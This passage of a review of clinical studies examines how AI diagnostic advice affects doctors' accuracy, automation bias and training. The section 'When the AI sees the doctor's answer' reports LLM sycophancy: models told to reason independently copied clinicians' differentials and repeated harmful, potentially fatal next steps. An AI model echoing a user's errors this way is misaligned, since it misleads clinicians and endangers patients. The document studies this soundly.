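Doctors in both groups scored significantly higher than doctors with conventional resources alone. Those who used AI first scored 3.0 points higher than those who used it second (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. But the interval makes it unlikely that reasoning first gave these doctors a large advantage in accuracy.

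The AI-first group also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test that matters most to a patient (p = 0.026). That is roughly a third of a point on a four-point scale. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the statistical test treated cases as independent even though each doctor contributed about four, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The two groups did equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, so if the advantage is real, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first made better decisions without giving better reasons.

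The AI-second group shows more about how doctors used the advice, because these doctors recorded their own assessments before seeing it. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Eight of the improved cases went from no points to full marks, while all but one of the declines were a single point, so consulting the AI helped on average. The AI-first group gave no earlier answers to compare, so nobody can count how often the AI misled them. A teaching hospital that wants to know when its AI harms trainees' decisions therefore has a reason to ask for their assessments first, whatever the effect on their scores.

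A third of the AI-second group (14 of 43) asked the AI nothing beyond the required input, compared with 3 of 27 in the AI-first group. All 14 still changed at least one answer. Kempt and Nagel's "exchange of reasons" doesn't describe what these doctors did very well, although the doctors may have found the AI's written critique sufficient.

Doctors who assessed each case before using AI spent 688 seconds on it, compared with 631 for those who used AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. Both differences are shorter than the two minutes per patient assumed earlier in this report, although real patients may take longer than vignettes.

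### What the scores leave open

The trial had no group of doctors who worked without AI. The 75% for conventional resources is the AI-second group's score on its first answers. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes any gain from simply looking at the case again, and no group reread its answers without the AI to measure that gain. The doctors might also have put less effort into first answers they knew they could revise. This probably didn't happen much, because the conventional group in Goh's trial had no such chance to revise and scored almost the same on the same vignettes.

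The order of the steps wasn't the only difference between the two groups. The AI-second group saw the comparison table automatically, except in the 10% of cases where the AI left it out, while the AI-first group had to ask for it. All six doctors who failed to follow the instructions were in the AI-second group, and some of them pasted in the vignette without their own answers. The researchers rightly kept these doctors in the main analysis, but that makes the AI-second procedure look a bit less effective than it might be when doctors follow it.

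A more serious limitation is that the trial measured doctors' performance only while they had the AI. A doctor who copied the AI's leading diagnoses and next steps would have scored about 87%, so we can't tell from the AI-first group's 85% how much of the reasoning the doctors did. Some were clearly paying attention. One noticed that the AI had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever, although the usual threshold is 100.4°F, and the AI acknowledged the mistake. But the researchers never asked either group to diagnose new patients later without the AI. We therefore don't know whether the participants, more than half of whom were residents, learned more from an hour of working in one order than in the other.

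Almost every doctor in both groups (96% and 97%) agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their differential. Since the AI-second group's decisions got worse in 8% of cases, some of that confidence was probably misplaced.

### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But the person who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that when a doctor had pasted in a differential, the AI's "independent" list often looked much like it.

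To check, the researchers took 29 cases from each group, drawn from the same two vignettes. The AI's list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of cases in which the AI had seen only the vignette. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% and 24%, respectively. The sample is small and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the transcripts, but the difference in diagnoses, about 14 cases against one, is too large to dismiss. The usual explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which developers may reinforce by training models on people's ratings of their answers.

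An AI influenced by the doctor's list no longer gives an independent second opinion. The 100-case example assumed that the doctor and the AI made unrelated errors, but here the AI can repeat the doctor's omissions. This may have lowered the AI-second group's scores. If so, some of the AI-first group's advantage came from what the doctors typed into the AI rather than from when they did their own thinking.

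In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale. They tested 21 versions of eight models, with various settings, on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first assessed the case alone. It was then given the case again with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one condition, the reasoning was expert and included the correct diagnosis. In the other, it came from an imaginary clinician who had not thought of the correct diagnosis, as when a trainee considers pneumonia, heart failure and asthma but not a clot.

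Misleading reasoning made the models less likely to include the correct diagnosis anywhere on their lists. The average fall was 5.4 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between models.

| Model | Change after misleading reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, without step-by-step reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3, with step-by-step reasoning | −3.9 |
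| GPT-5, without step-by-step reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high setting | +0.2 |

Models that reasoned step by step generally drifted less, and Gemini 3 Pro hardly drifted at all. The drift could shrink as hospitals adopt newer models. But doctors can't always tell which model a clinical product uses or how much reasoning its makers allow, and makers may limit reasoning because more of it costs more and takes longer.

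The models also repeated bad advice as their own recommendations. The imaginary clinician proposed next steps that could delay treatment or hurt the patient, and independent clinicians rated how much harm each could do. Of the steps that the raters thought could lead to death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8%, GPT-5 at its highest setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting 11.1%.

Expert reasoning had the opposite effect and raised the rate of correct diagnoses by 20.4 points on average. The expert's list already contained the right answer, so a model could improve its score by copying it. Lopez and colleagues say they can't easily separate copying from better reasoning, so the gain may not be a reason to tell the AI everything. Copying is a problem for the doctor even when she is right, because the AI appears to confirm a diagnosis it has only repeated.

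No practising doctors took part in these simulations, and the journal's cases are harder than most. But when the researchers applied GPT-4o to data from Everett's trial, the AI's list and the clinician's had at least three diagnoses in common in 8.3% of simulations before the AI was given the clinician's reasoning, and in 79.4% afterwards.

A doctor should write down her assessment but withhold it from the AI at first. A resident seeing the breathless woman with the swollen calf would record her differential, open a new chat and enter only the history, examination findings and test results. Once the AI has given its own list, she can show it hers and ask for objections. She should also leave out any diagnosis in a referral letter or earlier note, since it could influence the AI just as her own assessment could. If the AI is built into the hospital's records and can read her assessment as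 soon as she saves it, she may need to keep it somewhere else until the AI has answered.

Telling the AI to ignore the doctor's diagnosis is less reliable, as Everett's team found when they gave that instruction. Lopez and colleagues found that when the clinician explicitly expressed doubt, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading reasoning. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs also helped, reducing the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Software would have to do this in the background, because a resident could not do it during a ward round.

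### How often doctors change their answers

In some studies, doctors recorded an answer and then revised it after seeing an AI's independent assessment. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, on 100 written eye cases, which it assessed from the vignettes alone. Nine ophthalmologists (three residents, three fellows and three consultants) divided the cases so that each case went to one doctor of each grade. The doctors recorded three diagnoses and a plan, read AMIE's response and revised their answers if they wished.

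After reading AMIE's response, the ophthalmologists changed their differential in 32.3% of cases and their plan in 38.2%. One doctor changed the differential in 6% of cases and another in 55%, so the same advice can affect doctors very differently. Before reading the response, the doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first in 83.7% of cases, and AMIE did so in 83.0%. Afterwards the doctors' figure was about 87%, higher than either alone. In Everett's trial, by contrast, neither group of doctors outscored the AI. One plausible reason for the difference is that AMIE and the ophthalmologists were about equally accurate, so a doctor who knew when to disagree had more to contribute.

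Fellows' scores rose from 78% to 86% and consultants' from 83% to 87%, while residents' fell from 90% to 89%, a change of one case. Residents had started with the highest scores, perhaps because they still practised general ophthalmology and were closer to their exams, so they had less room to improve. Yet they liked the AI's writing most. In blinded comparisons of AMIE's account of a case with a human expert's, residents preferred AMIE's 67% of the time and consultants 36%. One participant described the effect of a confident wrong answer: "when the AI feels inappropriate, I start to doubt my own judgement."

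Sevgi and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without AMIE. They also warn that some revised plans may not reflect a change of mind. Busy doctors often write down only the next step, and after reading a full plan they may add things they already intended to do. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

A Romanian study suggests that an AI can change trainees' confidence more often than their conclusions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read 112 mammogram examinations, which gave 2,230 readings of individual breasts. The residents graded each breast on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious the images look, and rated their confidence from one to five. Four weeks later they looked again with their earlier answers and an AI's assessment in front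 of them.

The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, raising it in 372 readings and lowering it in 57. Exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Of the 216 category changes, 131 brought the resident closer to the experts' answer and 80 further from it.

When the residents changed a category, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had missed (79 readings) and that they trusted the AI over their own judgement (70 readings). When only their confidence changed, they gave trust in the AI as the reason in 271 of 325 readings. Pointing out a missed finding gives trainees a reason to look at the image again and learn from it, but trust in the AI can make them more confident without another look. The AI analysed only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents also had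 a set of images taken in thin layers through the breast.

The AI did help residents identify breasts in the range where a radiologist would consider a biopsy. They identified 72.0% of the breasts that the experts placed in that range without the AI and 82.3% with it, with no increase in false alarms. Cîrlig and colleagues caution that practice or a fresh look may account for part of the improvement, because every resident read without the AI first and with it second, and no group did a second reading without it. The residents were also judged only against the experts' opinion, and without biopsy results it is unknown whether they found more cancers.

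Readers were most likely to change their minds when they were unsure. Residents changed the category 27.0% of the time when they had rated their confidence in their first answer two out of five, and 3.6% of the time when they had rated it five. This seems sensible, but a wrong AI would then have the most influence on the readings where residents are least able to resist it. A confidence rating beside the first assessment would show a supervisor which readings those are.

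*AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can't Replace Your Doctor* (Doraiswamy and Benioff, 2025) describes a Duke University test of software that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in the brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease. The software helped expert radiologists find subtle spots but often flagged harmless blurs as dangerous. The team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully first, then use the tool as a second opinion. This is sensible advice for a tool with many false alarms, but the essay doesn't report a comparison with using the tool first.

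### AI that works during or before the consultation

In all these studies, someone had already gathered the findings. In a real consultation, the doctor decides what to ask and works out the diagnosis as she goes. An AI that listens to the conversation is hard to classify as a first or second opinion, because it makes suggestions while the doctor is still forming her own opinion.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a diagnostic AI with 13 family doctors in Madrid. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an AI. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a separate AI followed the conversation and displayed a changing list of diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, the doctor had no help.

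After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, doctors included the correct diagnosis in their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. They ranked it first in 57.0% with the AI and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the AI lasted about 11% longer. The doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so the gain over ordinary practice might be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

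The study also looked for overreliance. The AI ran in the background during the unassisted consultations too, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. When the AI was wrong and the doctor could see its suggestion, the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). That figure alone would overstate automation bias, because doctors who couldn't see the AI's wrong suggestion still gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points in the other direction to 36.8 points (p = 0.09), so the result is consistent with a sizeable amount of overreliance or none at all.

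The 40% also shows how much the errors of doctors and an AI can overlap even when neither sees the other's answer. Part of the overlap may arise because the tool's only input is what the doctor and the patient say. If the doctor never asks about a recent operation or looks at the patient's legs, the AI gets no information about them either. A doctor who has settled on asthma too early can therefore mislead the AI without stating her diagnosis. The copilot did suggest further questions, which should reduce the problem, but it can't give a fully independent opinion while it depends on her interview.

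The benefit seemed to depend on how hard the case was. In the hardest quarter of cases the AI raised accuracy by 43.9 points, and in the easiest quarter doctors did 7.7 points better without it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they judged difficulty by how often the unassisted doctors in the same study got the case right. A case that those doctors missed through bad luck would count as hard and make the AI look helpful. If later studies confirm the pattern, supervisors could ask trainees to manage straightforward patients alone and use the AI only for those who puzzle them.

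An AI can also give the first opinion, before the doctor sees the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two hospitals in western China that randomised 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists. Patients used their phones to chat with PreA, an LLM that took their history and wrote a report for the specialist, including likely diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on the report before the consultation began. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes in the group without it.

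To check whether specialists were adopting the AI's assessments without thinking, Tao and colleagues trained a computer program to distinguish the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. The program did no better than chance. The groups also did not differ in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the AI's content.

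The program's result is good evidence that the doctors didn't paste in the AI's text, but they had little opportunity to do so, because the researchers had them read its report on the patient's phone to prevent copying. A doctor could still have read "gastritis", accepted it and typed the word in her usual style, and the program would not have detected it. When the researchers compared the AI's reports with the doctors' notes on the same patients, the diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and conflicted in fewer than 6%, and the doctors had left the diagnosis blank in the rest. This agreement could mean that the AI was usually right or that doctors usually went along with it. To find out which, the researchers would need some of the specialists to record a diagnosis before they looked at the phone.

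## Experiments in which the AI was wrong

When an AI is usually right, a trial gives researchers few mistakes to study. In the Madrid copilot study, doctors saw a wrong suggestion in only 51 consultations, too few to settle whether the wrong suggestions had misled them. Many researchers therefore give clinicians a set of cases with deliberately wrong advice in some of them, don't reveal which, and count how often the clinicians get those cases right.

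The measured effect of wrong advice depends on the comparison a study uses. Suppose doctors diagnose some cases correctly 70% of the time on their own, 85% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Wrong advice has lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. A study that compared wrong advice only with correct advice would report a fall of 45 points, because it would include the 15 points that correct advice added.

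### Wrong labels on mammograms

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes an influential experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale and saw a suggested grade for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

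| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, an inexperienced radiologist graded two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and a very experienced one five or six.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The inexperienced ones might have done much worse than 79.7%. In the Romanian mammogram study, residents without AI matched the experts' exact category in only 46.6% of readings. So part of the 60-point gap probably reflects help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. Even so, the inexperienced readers graded only one case in five correctly when the suggestion was wrong, which suggests that many of them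 adopted the AI's grade.

An AI can also mislead a reader by leaving a cancer unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the comparison is with unaided reading, the 32-point fall does measure harm. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

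Doctors also follow wrong advice from people. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as either an AI's or a human expert's, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. A hospital that wants trainees to question a chatbot may therefore also have to let them question a consultant.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, and his colleagues tested the effect with an LLM in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in this randomised trial had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using ordinary references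 and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six vignettes.

Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given advice containing errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group given errors.

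These averages seem to understate the effect of each error, because they apparently cover all six cases, and the advice contained an error in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians given errors chose the right leading diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with altered advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Since the rest never read the advice, its effect on those who did was probably larger still.

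The same researchers had already run a trial in which trained physicians did much better with an LLM. According to LUMS, 58 licensed physicians took part, and those with GPT-4o had a mean diagnostic reasoning score of 71%, compared with 43% for those with conventional resources. (The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives the number of participants as 60.) The 28-point gain is far larger than the two-point gain in Goh's American trial. Training may explain part of the difference, but the Pakistani physicians also scored much lower without AI than the American ones, which left more room for improvement.

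The Pakistani trial that gave physicians three wrong answers out of six had no group without AI, so we don't know whether the wrong advice left them worse off than they would have been alone. Those physicians scored 73%, and physicians without AI in the other Pakistani trial scored 43%, but the scores aren't comparable because the participants were different and the vignettes may have been too.

### Doctors who had already given an answer

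In two experiments, doctors judged the same images with and without AI, so we can see how often wrong advice replaced a right answer. The rule that doctors reason first is supposed to make this less likely.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) tested 259 people in Sweden. More than half were doctors training in general practice, and the rest were qualified general practitioners and medical students. Participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each, imagining that each belonged to an 18-month-old boy with earache and a cold. For each, they chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities from an invented AI that was right about 18 and wrong about three.

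The AI raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%. On the three photographs it got wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. The published counts also show what happened to each combination of answers:

| First answer | AI's answer | Number of readings | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3,132 | 91% |
| Wrong | Right | 1,530 | 51% |
| Right | Wrong | 322 | 46% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 455 | 10% |

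Participants abandoned 54% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and corrected 51% of their wrong answers when it was right, so they were about as willing to follow bad advice as good. In readings where either the participant or the AI was right, but not both, participants settled on the right answer 50% of the time, the same as chance. They would have needed to get about 83% of these readings right to do better than the AI alone.

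Some of those changes had nothing to do with the AI. Participants turned 9% of their right answers into wrong ones even when the AI agreed with them. No group looked at the photographs a second time without advice. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder than the rest, so participants were probably more likely to change their first answers to them whatever the AI said. But these explanations are unlikely to account for a rise from 9% to 54%.

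Incorrect AI suggestions lowered the accuracy of the most experienced doctors, those with at least 11 years of clinical work, about as much as that of students. On the three photographs where the AI was wrong, these doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, and the students' fell from 35% to 17%. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", because they scored 0.9 on an index of automation bias on which a score above 1 means that the AI misled people. The index appears to be the number of right answers that participants abandoned divided by the number they kept, since that calculation for the whole sample (174 divided by 148) gives the reported 1.2. If so, a score of 0.9 means that the most experienced doctors abandoned about 47% of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

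The second experiment used a real AI and the mistakes it actually made. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and doctors check it with a camera for early tumours. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos with and without an AI that highlights suspicious areas. The AI was wrong in 154 of the 1,034 decisions analysed (15%).

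Roser and colleagues report that 20 of 122 changes of mind (16.4%) went from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice from the AI. These changes made up 1.9% of all decisions, but neither percentage shows how often doctors resisted a mistake. Doctors had been right without AI in 70 of the decisions where the AI was wrong, and they abandoned 20 of those answers (29%).

The endoscopists were also reluctant to accept good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer in 86 of 240 decisions (36%) and kept the wrong one in the other 154. They rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. In interviews, they often couldn't give a specific reason for disregarding the AI, and some said its answer "did not feel right". When they and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, the endoscopists chose the right answer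 44% of the time, well below the 77% they needed to do better than the AI alone.

So answering first did not stop participants from dropping right answers. But participants in both studies made quick judgements of images, and neither study tested what happens when a doctor writes down reasons for a diagnosis and rereads them beside the AI's answer. Hedman's participants may have forgotten many of their first answers by the time they saw the photographs again, which a written assessment would at least prevent.

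Neither study suggests that doctors can rely on their confidence after reading the AI's advice. In the ear study, participants' confidence before seeing the advice averaged 3.2 out of 6 on the three difficult photographs and 4.0 on the others. After wrong advice, their confidence was still 3.2, but their accuracy had fallen by 16 points. When endoscopists changed a right answer to a wrong one, their confidence rose from 2.8 to 3.8 on a scale from zero to nine, although this is based on 31 decisions and could be due to chance. Low confidence before seeing the AI's answer can indicate a hard case, but higher confidence afterwards may only mean that the doctor and the AI agree.

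In the Barrett's study, a better clue was whether the AI's highlighting stayed in place or flickered. The highlighting was stable in 82.2% of the changes that corrected a mistake, but in only 37.5% of the changes that introduced one. A chatbot that writes every diagnosis in the same fluent prose doesn't give its user this kind of clue.

### Lists, plain answers and step-by-step reasoning

An explanation might help a doctor notice the AI's mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no LLM. The other three each saw GPT-4's answer in a different form: a single diagnosis with little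 or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept the mistakes GPT-4 made and added none.

| Format of the answer | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
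| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant.)

The list did worst, although it looks most like a differential diagnosis and is the format a trainee is likely to request. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named conditions give an illusion of completeness, so a doctor stops looking for a sixth. They cite older research on "fault trees", diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, which found that people overlook causes the diagram leaves out. A trainee who has her own list can more easily see what is missing from the AI's.

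Step-by-step reasoning may have helped less than the table suggests, because asking GPT-4 for reasoning also made the diagnoses it gave radiologists more accurate. When the researchers looked only at patients for whom every format was right or every format was wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, though this also removed many of the cases in which the formats could make a difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

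Spitzer and colleagues think that radiologists used GPT-4's reasoning to catch its mistakes. Their figures support this compared with the list, but hardly compared with a single diagnosis. Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong answer about 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw a single diagnosis with almost no reasoning. The reasoning seems to have helped more when GPT-4 was right. Radiologists then accepted its diagnosis at least 91% of the time if they saw the reasoning, compared with 81% to 90% if they saw a single diagnosis.

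The first diagnosis on the list was wrong for seven of the 20 patients and the step-by-step diagnosis for four, so some of the difference between the formats may come from the patients. A radiologist who gave the same answer as GPT-4 also may not have been following it, since doctors in the Madrid study often gave the copilot's wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

Sánchez is sceptical that explanations protect doctors, because an explanation written to justify an answer can increase trust without helping anyone tell whether the answer is right. A trainee can get more from a chatbot's reasoning by checking each step against the patient's record. If the chatbot rules out a clot in the breathless woman's lung because her legs are normal, but her calf is recorded as swollen, the trainee can see the mistake without knowing the diagnosis.

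### Experience, training and warnings

The evidence that experience protects doctors from wrong AI advice is mixed, though it is the protection senior doctors are most likely to assume they have. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be right despite wrong advice. In the ear study, experienced doctors lost as many points as students did. In the Barrett's study, experts abandoned 5 of 18 right answers after wrong advice and the other participants abandoned 15 of 52, nearly the same proportion, but there were only four experts.

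Teachers cannot give trainees experience in advance. The experienced doctors in these studies had spent most of their careers reading images without modern AI. If those years of unaided practice protect them from the AI's errors, doctors who train with AI may not gain the same protection as they become more experienced.

The Pakistani trials don't show that training works either, because they had no untrained group for comparison. Sánchez makes this point about the error trial. Training may have reduced the harm from wrong advice, but a lot of harm remained after a 20-hour course that included lessons on judging AI output.

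A warning takes much less effort than a course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings on non-clinicians in three experiments with an invented illness, Lyndsay Syndrome. Participants looked at pictures of tissue containing dark and light cells. Half were told that mostly dark cells meant the patient was ill, and half that mostly light cells did. An invented AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong about all ten that had one particular mixture, such as 40% dark and 60% light cells. Participants then saw 25 more samples without the AI.

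The first experiment had 175 university students, and the third had 243 adults recruited online. These are the error rates for the mixture that the AI always got wrong:

| What participants were told | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
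| Experiment 3: AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend that developers state how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. Students told how often the AI was wrong did better than those told how often it was right, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the group told that 20% of recommendations were wrong did significantly better than the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

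The second experiment tested the general warning on 198 adults recruited online. With the AI on, the warning cut errors from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated the test and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. The warning had more effect after the researchers switched the AI off. Warned participants then did not differ significantly in errors from people who had never had the AI, while unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than that group. This result is modest, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

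The task was so easy that people without AI made hardly any mistakes on the relevant samples, so participants with AI were giving up answers they could have worked out by looking. Many also knew that the AI made mistakes. Students who had received no information about its accuracy estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%. They still followed more of its mistakes than either of the other groups. A general warning doesn't help people find which recommendations are wrong.

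The errors that remained after the AI was removed are a small example of mis-skilling, because participants had learned a wrong rule from the AI and applied it on their own. This happened within minutes, on an artificial task with a mistake that never varied, so the experiment can't show how long a medical student would keep a wrong pattern. But it suggests a reason to tell trainees promptly when a chatbot has misled them, before they use the same pattern on another patient.

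A more specific warning would mark the cases where the AI is least reliable. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial registration, describes an attempt to do this with ChatGPT-5.1 by combining information about the model's usual accuracy with a coloured confidence signal for each case. The signal can help only if the colours match the model's real mistakes, and a confident colour beside a wrong diagnosis could be worse than no signal.

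### From planted errors to hospital practice

The invented AI in the ear study was wrong in 14% of cases, the one in the mammogram experiment was wrong in 30% of its last 40 cases, and the altered chatbot in Pakistan was wrong in half. Sánchez thinks the mammogram figure is far higher than the error rate of systems in clinical use, so it doesn't indicate how large the effect would be in routine screening. The objection is fair for mammography, where hospitals use specialised tools for a narrow task.

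High error rates are more realistic for harder tasks. GPT-4 gave the wrong leading diagnosis in 20% to 35% of Spitzer's cases without anyone planting errors. In the Boston emergency study, o1's list of diagnoses omitted the correct one for about a third of patients at triage. Some tools in routine use have done much worse. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false.

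A lower error rate would put fewer patients at risk, but it might make doctors more likely to follow each mistake. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. A radiologist whose software is wrong once in a hundred scans may see months of correct answers and gradually stop checking. None of these experiments tested this by varying the error rate. Experiments with planted errors could therefore overestimate the total harm in a hospital and still underestimate how readily a doctor would accept a single mistake.

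How the AI's mistakes arise also matters. In the ear study, an author made up the AI's answers, and the three wrong ones fell on photographs that participants already found difficult. Real tools may also fail on difficult cases, but they can fail on easy ones too, where a doctor would notice. The Barrett's and radiology studies deserve more weight here because they used mistakes the AI actually made. After wrong advice, doctors in the Barrett's study abandoned 29% of their right answers, about half the proportion in the ear study, although differences in the task and the participants could also explain this.

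No patient could be harmed in these experiments. On a ward, fear of harming someone might make a doctor more careful, and a long night shift might make her less careful. She can also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, while participants in the experiments could do little more than look at the case and the advice.

Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of AI support in real breast screening, involving 105,934 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Fewer cancers came to light before the next screening with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76), whereas there should have been more if radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI failed to flag them. Individual radiologists may still have missed cancers that they would have found alone, but the AI's help outweighed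 those losses. The result applies to one AI system in one country's screening programme, where the radiologists already knew how to read a mammogram.

Routine records are harder to interpret for open-ended diagnosis. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the first one listed in 60.9%. The review rightly treats these figures as measures of agreement, not accuracy, because the clinicians had seen the list before they chose.

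## Experiments on what trainees learn when AI helps them

A trainee who diagnoses well with a chatbot may have learned from it or may only be repeating its answers. Researchers can find out which by having her diagnose new patients without it. Of the experiments described so far, only Vicente and Matute's tested people again after switching the AI off, and it used an invented illness and participants who weren't clinicians.

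Studies of AI and trainees measure three different outcomes, and a good result on one says little about the others.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Performance with the AI | Give the same cases to people with and without the AI |
| Unaided performance afterwards | Let one group use the AI for a time, then give everyone new cases without it |
| Ability to judge AI output | Show people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and count how often they accept each |

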